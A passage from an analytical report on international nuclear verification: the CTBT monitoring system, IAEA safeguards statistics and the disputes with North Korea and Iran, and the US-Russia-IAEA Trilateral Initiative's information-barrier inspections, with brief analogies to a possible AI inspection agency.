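The third test, which ran from January 1995 to February 2000, replaced the four centres with one in Arlington. The plan called for 58 primary stations and 93 auxiliary ones, with national centres supplying further data. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, reported after the first year that a single centre could handle the volume of data and that an international staff could run it efficiently. Recruiting countries had been harder and slower than expected. At that point 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations, and coverage was uneven, so many of the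 conclusions applied only to certain regions. The Arlington centre later took in data from other kinds of sensor. By the end of the test, it had published bulletins covering 99,212 events.

### What passed into the treaty

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in Geneva in January 1994, under a mandate that included taking account of the group's work. Members of the group also joined the talks. Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report written during the talks, names Peter Marshall of Britain as coordinator for technical verification and Ralph Alewine of the United States as coordinator for the data centre. Both had been in the group since the 1980s.

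By the end of 1995 the negotiators had largely agreed on the monitoring system, including where most of the stations would go. The draft still contained more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. The negotiators had made little progress on inspections, on the membership of the organisation's governing body, or on how the treaty would enter into force.

The finished treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations. Of these, 50 are primary seismic stations and 120 are auxiliary seismic stations, numbers close to those planned for the third test. The rest detect sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, or collect radioactive particles and gases. All send data to one international centre in Vienna, which took over the Arlington software in stages up to 2002. Ringdal and colleagues trace the basic design to the group's first report, in 1978.

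The treaty also keeps the group's division of labour. The secretariat in Vienna collects and analyses data, but the member states decide whether an event was a violation. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the IAEA, where the secretariat makes the assessment. A government that would never accept a foreign verdict can agree to this arrangement, but it also allows two rivals to announce opposite conclusions from the same data.

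### How much the group's methods explain

Former members give several reasons for their success. Ringdal and colleagues stress that the experts could work independently but had a clear mandate from a political body. In his 1996 paper Ringdal credited careful preparation, small trials before large ones, and evaluation by people who knew the system but did not operate it. Console writes at length about the group's social gatherings. Donald Springer, an American member, invited all the experts to a reception at his hotel once every session.

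The group was only partly independent. It described its own members as "government appointed experts", and any government could block a report. The US Defense Department, an interested party, paid for the large seismic array in Norway that made Ringdal's institute important, because the site was good for recording Soviet tests. By a strict standard, the group was a committee of states with unusually technical delegates. It still meets the definition of a neutral technical intermediary, because neither superpower could control the result and its chairmen came from a country outside both alliances.

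The group also had an easier job than many intermediaries because it never had to report that a country had broken a promise. Neither superpower therefore had reason to attack it for an unwelcome finding. Its twenty years of good relations are weak evidence that a body that judges compliance could keep the trust of both sides.

The treaty's timing depended on politics. The group had its basic design in 1978, but full negotiations began only in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had carried out its last test. Even then, according to Acronym, France and China had domestic reasons for preventing a treaty before 1996, and China wanted to continue testing in the meantime. In 1995 the nuclear powers argued over whether to permit very small explosions but could not agree on a limit. President Clinton chose to ban all of them after an outcry over French testing and a study in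 which American experts found that small tests would do little to keep the arsenal safe.

In 1996 governments accepted a test ban that no seismic network could fully verify. The treaty, as printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", however small. In 1963 doubts about identifying small underground tests had helped prevent a complete ban. By 1996 monitoring was far better, and the nuclear powers had also become willing to accept some doubt.

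According to a poster on the website of the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing to implement the treaty, the group kept the idea of a ban alive when governments lacked the will for one, and showed that verification was feasible. The record supports this more modest claim. When governments were ready to negotiate, the negotiators had a working prototype and people from many countries who knew how to run it. Without them, the talks would probably have taken longer, and the political opportunity might have passed before they finished.

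### A working system without a treaty in force

The Conference on Disarmament needed a consensus to approve the treaty, but its negotiations ended in August 1996 without reaching one (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported in September that nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying.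 India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The monitoring system operates anyway. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that 293 of the 321 stations were certified at the end of 2025, including one in China certified that year. The system has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Its budget for 2026 and 2027 will not keep pace with inflation, although much of the equipment is ageing.

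In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 with a yield in the hundreds of tons. In response, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) said that the organization's monitoring network can detect test explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The broadcaster KION quoted Floyd as adding that the network "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a test that day. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement to refute the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

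Washington then released more detail. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reported that Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, gave an exact time and a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, twelve seconds apart. NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test* carried Floyd's conclusion that this data alone was not enough to assess their cause with confidence. His statements therefore neither cleared China nor supported the American charge. An inspection of the site soon after the event might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires both the United States and China to ratify it.

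## The IAEA secretariat and the measurement of nuclear diversion

The IAEA's staff, unlike those of the test-ban organisation, regularly enter the countries they monitor and draw conclusions about compliance. They work mainly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which every party except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make nuclear weapons. Those parties must accept IAEA safeguards, meant to stop them diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. The treaty does not specify how much missing material counts as a diversion, or how soon inspectors must discover it. A plant that processes tonnes of plutonium can never account for every gram, so inspectors need an agreed figure to decide which shortfalls are suspicious.

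### From a promise to a model agreement

After the treaty entered into force in March 1970, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, set up a committee to write a standard safeguards agreement. About 50 countries took part between June 1970 and March 1971. The committee's text, known by its document number INFCIRC/153, is the model for the agreement that each non-nuclear-weapon state signs with the agency. It does not cover the nuclear powers' warhead material.

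Countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, feared that inspectors would slow their plants and learn commercial secrets, while American and Soviet competitors would escape inspection. The secretariat had carried out inspections under earlier, narrower agreements since the early 1960s, and it supplied working papers and draft clauses for the delegations to debate. Scientists at the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany also shaped the technical approach. They wanted inspectors to rely on accounts and instruments at a few agreed points and to have less freedom to move around a plant.

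Bunn's *International Safeguards* summarises the goal of INFCIRC/153 as "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. INFCIRC/153 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that a state is building a bomb, only that material is missing and the state cannot show where it went. This helps a neutral body, because rivals are unlikely to accept an outsider's judgement of intentions.

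Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them with their own measurements. Seals and cameras watch the material between visits. For each section of a plant, the agency works out the material unaccounted for (MUF) over a period:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state the amount of material unaccounted for, together with its margin of error. It also limits routine inspections at a plant handling plutonium to $30\sqrt{E}$ person-days a year, where $E$ is the plant's annual throughput or its stock, whichever is larger, in kilograms. A plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg would get at most 2,683 person-days, or about nine inspectors working full time. Governments disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be, and the formula gave them something specific to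 negotiate.

The committee did not put numbers on "significant" or "timely", but the secretariat did later in the 1970s, with advice from a standing group of specialists. It defined a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material that the agency could not rule out being enough for a bomb. Bunn gives the figures as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it.

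The timeliness goals depend roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel, and a year for uranium that would need more enrichment. These targets are for planning inspections and do not permit a state to lose 7 kg of plutonium. No parliament ratified them. An AI agency on this model, such as Belfield's, would probably also have to set its most important numbers after the negotiations had ended.

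### What the statistics can miss

Suppose that a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, which is about the design capacity of the Rokkasho plant in Japan. The operators close the books once a year, and all the measurement errors together have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1% of throughput:

$$\sigma = 0.01 \times 8{,}000 = 80 \text{ kg}$$

Even if nobody takes anything, the accounts will be off by more than 80 kg in about one year out of three. Inspectors therefore need an alarm level that honest operators will rarely reach. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they must set it at $1.645\sigma$, or about 132 kg.

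A state that removed exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For inspectors to have a 90% chance of noticing, the loss would have to be

$$(1.645 + 1.282) \times 80 \approx 234 \text{ kg}$$

That is about 29 significant quantities. To detect the loss of one significant quantity with the same confidence, the plant would have to cut its measurement error from 1% to about 0.03%.

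Calculating the material balance more often helps inspectors detect a sudden theft. In one month the plant handles about 667 kg, so the standard deviation falls to 6.7 kg and inspectors could detect a loss of about 20 kg, or 2.4 significant quantities. This ignores errors in measuring the plutonium in the pipes and tanks at the end of the month. A patient state could take less than 20 kg every month. If each month's errors were independent, they would partly cancel out over the year, and inspectors could detect a total loss of about 68 kg. If the same badly calibrated instrument caused the error every month, the detectable loss would rise back to 234 kg.

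Accounting alone therefore cannot safeguard a plant this large. The agency also relies on cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which a state would have to defeat to get the plutonium out. These measures let inspectors report that they saw no sign of plutonium leaving, but inspectors still cannot confirm from the accounts that all of it is there.

Critics have long argued that the significant quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that a state with 1940s technology could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 3 kg, and that a more skilled state could do it with less. They wanted the agency to cut its figure for plutonium to 1 kg.

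The agency replies that a significant quantity is larger than a bomb's core because it allows for material a state would lose while processing and shaping the metal. The figures are also meant to describe a country making its first bomb, which would probably choose a cautious design.

A lower figure would also cost more. Imagine a store of 100 sealed containers, each holding 1 kg of plutonium. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of $d$ emptied containers, inspectors must open about

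$$n = 100\,(1 - 0.1^{1/d})$$

Reducing the significant quantity from 8 kg to 1 kg lowers $d$ from 8 to 1 and raises the number of containers inspectors open from 25 to 90.

The allowance for losses is reasonable, but the assumption of a cautious beginner has weakened as knowledge of bomb design has spread. The dispute makes little practical difference at the 8,000 kg plant, because a loss of 8 kg could go undetected in the accounts as easily as a loss of 1 kg. The timeliness goals may be the bigger weakness, because the agency itself estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, well within the one-month goal.

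The secretariat chose the 8 kg figure before it knew which countries' accounts would fail, and it applied the same figure to Japan, West Germany and North Korea. The figure is imperfect, but this consistency makes it politically useful, because a government that dislikes a finding can criticize the figure but cannot easily claim that the agency invented it for that case.

### North Korea and the power to interpret

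The accounts cover only material that a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while they were routinely checking its declared material. In February 1992 the Board affirmed that the agency could go beyond routine inspections and use special inspections to look for undeclared material. INFCIRC/153 already allowed special inspections when the information from a state was "not adequate" for the agency to do its job. The staff had to decide what counted as adequate, and they soon had to do so for North Korea.

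North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in its reprocessing plant with cloths and sent the dust to laboratories. The plutonium-241 in plutonium decays into americium-241 at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more often than it admitted, but inspectors could not tell from the samples how much it had separated.

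The best remaining evidence was the waste. American satellite photographs showed two sites near the plant that appeared to store it. North Korea seemed to have disguised the sites, and called them military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, asked for a special inspection of both. The agency had never before demanded one at undeclared sites against a state's wishes. Later that month the secretariat showed the photographs to the Board in a closed session, and the Board backed the request.

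North Korea objected that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile country. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2, with China against, to find North Korea in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but the special inspection never took place.

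INFCIRC/153 does not mention satellite photographs from a member state. IAEA staff judged that they could consider such information, and that a state could not close a site to them by calling it military. These judgments were as much legal as technical, and they would have been much harder to defend if the agency had started from the photographs. Instead, it had already found a discrepancy in its own samples and used the photographs to decide where to look next.

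A secretariat that accepts intelligence must also be willing to reject it. In March 2003 Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States, which had given the agency the documents, invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The episode is some of the best evidence that the agency is independent, but it also shows that a correct finding can do little to stop a government that has already decided to act.

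The cases of Iraq and North Korea led the agency to ask for wider powers. In a report for the US Department of Energy, Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994) wrote that safeguards now had to give assurance that a state had not diverted declared material and, in addition, that it had no undeclared nuclear activities. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must report on related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors may visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

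The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and a state can stop applying it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol provisionally for two periods, the second ending in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material until Iran applies the protocol again.

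### Iran and the loss of access

The dispute with Iran since 2025 is a harder test, because an influential member of the agency has gone to war with the country under inspection. The investigation behind the dispute began in 2019. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) records that the Board asked for a full report in November 2024 and that the agency issued it on 31 May 2025. The report covered nuclear material and activities at places Iran had never declared. Israel had publicly named one of these places in 2018, after seizing documents in Tehran, and inspectors later found uranium particles in samples taken there. As in North Korea, a hostile state gave the agency a lead, and the agency then collected its own physical evidence.

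On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it did not find that Iran had diverted any. The governments on the Board reached the legal conclusion using facts the secretariat had supplied.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began, one day after Iran declared the plant, but the visit never happened. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it.

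In September 2025 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By 19 November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2025). The next day the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium. Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in response. The secretariat thus lost the arrangement it had negotiated because of pressure from governments on the Board, although it is uncertain whether Iran would ever have let inspectors into the bombed sites.

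Grossi attended indirect talks between Washington and Tehran as a technical adviser on 17 and 26 February 2026. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. In June, after the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on peace, he said the agency had held a first technical exchange with Iranian officials in Switzerland. Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) also quoted a senior Iranian diplomat, who ruled out visits to the bombed facilities before a final deal with Washington and the end of all sanctions.

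The main gap in the agency's knowledge is the uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of it and estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg when the bombing started. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) notes that under the agency's guidelines inspectors should normally verify such material every month. By November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months.

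### The charge of bias

Some of Iran's accusations of bias against the agency are stronger than others. Its law of July 2025 cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On the first day of the bombing, Grossi had told the Board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and had recalled resolutions by the agency's members that call such attacks a violation of international law, but he did not give Iran the condemnation it wanted. Condemning the United States by name might have satisfied Tehran, but it would probably have damaged the agency's standing in Washington.

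Iran's foreign ministry also argues that there was no non-compliance and that the accusation results from the attacks. But the Board made its finding before the attacks began and based it on conduct going back to 2019. Iran has a better case on access, because the attacks did end the inspections. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued in November 2026 that blaming Iran for the interruption would mean "reversing cause and effect", according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. But the agency says it has been ready to return for a long time, and Iran has kept it out of even most undamaged facilities in 2026.

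The Board is a political body. In June 2026 it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to call on Iran to provide information and access, Newsday reported. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed both resolutions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against both.

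In their statement to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four sponsors said that the agency's statute required the referral once the Board had found non-compliance, and that the Board had postponed this "mandatory action" for more than a year to give Iran time. A duty that governments can put off for 15 months leaves a good deal of room for politics, which helps explain why Iran distrusts the Board, even if the staff are unbiased.

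Iran's most serious complaint, which it made to member states in November 2026, is that the United States, as a member of the Board, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nothing guaranteed it would not use the information for further attacks. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The fear of leaks has some basis, since Reuters and the Associated Press both saw the agency's confidential report on Iran the day it went to member states that month, but this does not prove that inspection data guided any strike. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s to the same fear.

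### What remains when a party withdraws consent

The agency can still monitor Iranian sites by satellite. In February 2026, commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The images could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium away or bringing in building materials, and Iran refused the agency's request to inspect the tunnels. The agency also does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan enrichment plant, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

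The secretariat can also withhold assurance. In January 2026 it warned Iran that, without declarations and access, it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. It has also been careful not to claim that Iran has diverted any. This restraint is good evidence that the staff are trying to remain neutral, even though it satisfies neither Iran nor the governments that want a verdict.

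Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi insists Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and that he told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation". But inspectors cannot force their way into a plant. The Board can report a state to the Security Council, which can impose penalties, but Murphy thought action against Iran unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. A state can also lawfully end the obligation by giving three months' notice that it is leaving the NPT. North Korea announced its departure in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Iran has stayed in the treaty and says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow.

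By the end of November 2026, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran since the summer had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. Talks between the United States and Iran were deadlocked. The agency had suggested that Iran let inspectors return through "technical and gradual measures", but Iran replied that it could not even discuss inspections while the United States threatened to attack.

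## The Trilateral Initiative: inspecting secret nuclear material

Iran complains that whatever IAEA inspectors learn could reach a hostile government. Between 1996 and 2002, the agency worked with the United States and Russia on a way for inspectors to check plutonium from dismantled nuclear weapons while learning almost nothing. The project, called the Trilateral Initiative, produced a working instrument and a nearly finished legal agreement, but neither country ever submitted any plutonium under it.

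After the Cold War, the United States and Russia had more plutonium than their arsenals needed. In 1993 the United States placed two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards, but it could take them back at will. The Trilateral Initiative was meant to make such steps permanent. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997), Russia's atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov, US Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Hans Blix of the IAEA launched the Initiative.

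### What inspectors could not see

Much of the surplus plutonium was still in the form of weapon parts. In ordinary safeguards, inspectors measure all the nuclear properties of a material and take samples, which here would have revealed design secrets. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries get nuclear weapons, and the IAEA employs people from many such countries. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the Initiative, explained in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that Russia and the United States could not even declare the parts' properties without breaking Article I and their own laws.

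The two countries could have removed the secrets by melting the parts down and recasting them before any inspection, but Shea warned that this might take decades. On the other hand, inspectors who merely counted sealed containers could not tell whether they held plutonium or lead. (An inspector of frontier AI would face a similar problem with secret model weights.)

The three parties also had to decide how much the inspectors should confirm. They considered checking that each item was a warhead of a particular model, or following warheads from when they left their missiles, but both options posed greater security risks. Shea recalls in a later article, *The Trilateral Initiative*, that the parties chose to accept secret weapon parts without trying to establish that they were weapon parts. An inspector would therefore be able to confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not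 that Russia had dismantled a warhead.

### Three questions and a coloured light

The experts looked for a measurement that could not reveal a secret and found none. They decided instead to let a machine make the full measurement, compare the results with thresholds that were not secret, and show the inspector only whether the item passed. Such a machine is called an information barrier, and each property it tests is an attribute. The Initiative settled on three:

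- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in American and Russian weapons.
- The mass of plutonium is above a minimum agreed for each storage site.

The machine has two detectors. One records the energies of gamma rays, which differ from one isotope to another, so it can identify plutonium and work out the ratio. The other counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger and release several neutrons at once, and the number of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. The computer then uses the gamma-ray result to find the total mass. In slightly simplified form, if the neutrons indicate 173 g of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that it makes up 8.65% of the plutonium, the total is

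$$\frac{173\ \text{g}}{0.0865} = 2{,}000\ \text{g}$$

The inspector sees neither figure, only a green light if the mass is above the threshold and a red one if it is not. A thousand containers that pass a 2 kg test hold at least two tonnes of plutonium, but they might hold four. This minimum is enough for disarmament, because a state cannot get credit for plutonium it has not given up.

Ordinary safeguards are designed around the "significant quantity", 8 kg of plutonium, or roughly enough for one bomb. The experts also needed a different threshold for this work, because one more bomb would make little difference to a country with thousands. They assumed that removing about 1% of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change, and used this figure to decide how many containers to check. For a stock of 34 tonnes, 1% is 340 kg, or more than 42 significant quantities. If 50 containers in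 a store of 5,000 were empty, inspectors who measured about 225 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

### Two parties who must trust the same machine

The host country has to be sure that the machine leaks no secret data, which specialists call certification, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it, which they call authentication. The two checks conflict because the host wants to keep the machine closed and under its own control, and never to let a foreigner examine it once it has held secret data. From the outside, the inspector could not tell whether such a machine was measuring the material or just lighting three green bulbs on a timer.

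*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes how the joint American, Russian and IAEA design guarded against leaks. Shielding stopped electromagnetic signals from getting in or out. The machine had no hard drive and kept secret data only in memory that went blank when it lost power. Operators could only press a few simple switches. If anyone opened the machine during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cut the power.

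Authentication was harder. Mayhew's *Verification Is Possible* (2021) explains that if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the host would have examined it using secret methods and might have rejected it without giving a reason or even returning it. In 2001 Shea expected the host to manufacture the equipment, and called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

Part of the answer was joint design. Inspectors who had helped to write the specifications would know what every component was for, and could more easily spot one that did not belong. They could also test the machine on plutonium that was not secret, using an "open" mode that displayed all the data. A dishonest host might then build a machine that gave correct results only in open mode. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes a safeguard against this in the version that Russia eventually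 built. One computer controlled the mode and another made the measurements, and no information could pass from the first to the second. A rigged program might still identify a familiar test sample by its radiation, so inspectors would also need to check the hardware and software.

They could do that by random selection, which MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues (2010), in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, set out. The host offers several identical copies of the machine. The inspectors pick one for use and another to take home, where they can dismantle it completely. Suppose that the host offers ten copies and has rigged five. It gets away with this only if the inspectors use a rigged copy and take home an honest one, and the chance of that is

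$$\frac{5}{10} \times \frac{5}{9} \approx 28\%$$

If the inspectors take three copies home, the chance falls to 6%. But a host that rigs only one copy has a 10% chance of success no matter how many spares the inspectors examine, so they would want many copies to choose from.

Random selection works only if the copies stay identical. The machine in use may spend years in the host's building, far from the inspectors, who cannot open it after it has measured a secret object. MacArthur and colleagues therefore say that random selection changes the authentication problem but does not solve it. They also recommend building the machine from small modules, because a complete neutron counter is expensive to duplicate and awkward to ship.

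### What the scientists built

American scientists demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. The following summer they showed Russian visitors a second one, built outside the Initiative, and used it to measure a real weapon component. Langner and colleagues report that both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic data. They suggested letting only the host read error codes, over a one-way link that the host could not use to tamper with the machine.

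The most complete version of the inspection equipment was the AVNG. The United States paid for it and a Russian weapons institute built it (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*). It was demonstrated in Sarov in June 2009, almost seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended.

*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes the three days. The American observers were not allowed into the secure area, so they sat in a conference room and watched each morning's measurements on video in the afternoon. To check that the video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave, and they chose one of the samples themselves.

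The machine tested whether a sample contained plutonium, had a ratio below 0.1 and had a mass above 2 kg. A 3.5 kg sample of weapons-grade plutonium passed all three tests. A 1 kg sample of the same grade failed on mass, and a 1 kg sample with a ratio of 0.25 failed on both mass and ratio. The Russians then measured this last sample again in secure mode, and the lights were still correct. The sample was a sensible choice because a host trying to cheat would want green lights for material that should fail. The machine also shut down properly when the operators opened a door or cut the power.

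The demonstration showed that the method worked and that Russian security officials could accept it. It was a less convincing test of authentication, because the observers were never in front of the machine while it ran, and the IAEA would still have had to make sure that nobody had altered it. Thron and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector will generally have to settle for many layers of partial assurance.

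### The draft agreement

The legal work had reached a ninth draft by late 2001. The IAEA's lawyers had considered adapting its existing agreements with the United States and Russia, but these were voluntary, let a state withdraw material, and provided for inspections only when the agency had spare money. The new model called for separate agreements between the agency and each country. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) reports a seminar at which Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, explained that the agency's statute already allowed it to take on such work.

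Under the draft, each state would decide which material to submit, but it could not reverse that decision and would have to accept inspections. Monitoring would end only in a few cases, for example if the material had been used up or diluted so much that nobody could recover it for nuclear purposes. The negotiators never settled what counted as irrecoverable. In parallel talks on plutonium disposal, the Americans thought that sealing plutonium in glass with highly radioactive waste was enough, while Russian experts thought a state could undo this too easily.

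No one settled who would pay, either. Mayhew cites an unofficial cost estimate of $10 million a year, which is small compared with the $6.6 billion that Shea said in 2001 the United States expected to spend on disposing of its plutonium.

### Why neither country used it

In September 2002 the American and Russian governments announced that the Initiative had completed its task. They promised to begin talks "without delay" on future cooperation between the three parties, but the talks never took place.

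Shea blames politics for the failure to complete the Initiative. He writes that the two countries were close to agreeing on the model agreement in November 2001, and had essentially agreed on arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. But the new Bush administration did not support a disarmament programme that an NPT conference had adopted in 2000, which included completing the Initiative. Putin's government was also less interested than its predecessor.

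He adds that a separate agreement in 2000, under which the United States and Russia would each dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium, drew attention away from the Initiative. Different American officials negotiated it, and the IAEA first heard of it when the talks were almost over. Russia suspended that agreement in 2016 and formally withdrew in 2025 (Slivyak, 2025, *How Russia Tried to Con the U.S. Out of Money*).

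Mayhew agrees that political will ran out, but thinks the project was also vulnerable because it was only a feasibility study, which governments could drop as easily as they could give it resources. He also stresses how much was unfinished, including authentication, costs and the meaning of irreversibility. The working group's final report, which Shea quotes, "found no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from inspecting the material. That seems too optimistic, because the agency had no agreed way to authenticate the machine.

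The two countries also disagreed about what to submit. The United States wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of weapons, and wanted Russia to offer similar amounts in similar forms. Russia preferred to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. The two governments could probably have resolved all these problems if they had been determined to, since their scientists went on to finish the AVNG even though there was no treaty to use it under.

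### Inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons

From 2007, Britain and Norway studied whether a country without nuclear weapons could verify the dismantling of a warhead. In a working paper for an NPT conference, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) call this the first such collaboration between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state. In a June 2009 exercise, they swapped roles to avoid giving away secrets. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb called Odin, and British experts played inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

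The inspectors followed the bomb's core from container to container for several days. They used a jointly designed information barrier four times to confirm that the core was still there, and scanned all other containers to make sure none carried radioactive material out. The host supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter set in glue, whose random pattern they could photograph and compare later. The designers had built the barrier from ordinary components to make it easier to authenticate. Before use, the host could swap any module for a spare and let the inspectors examine it. After use, only the data processing module would be off limits.

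Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Still, they reported high confidence that they had tracked the same object from start to finish. The result is encouraging, but it is limited because Torland never tried to cheat and the teams only pretended to authenticate their equipment.

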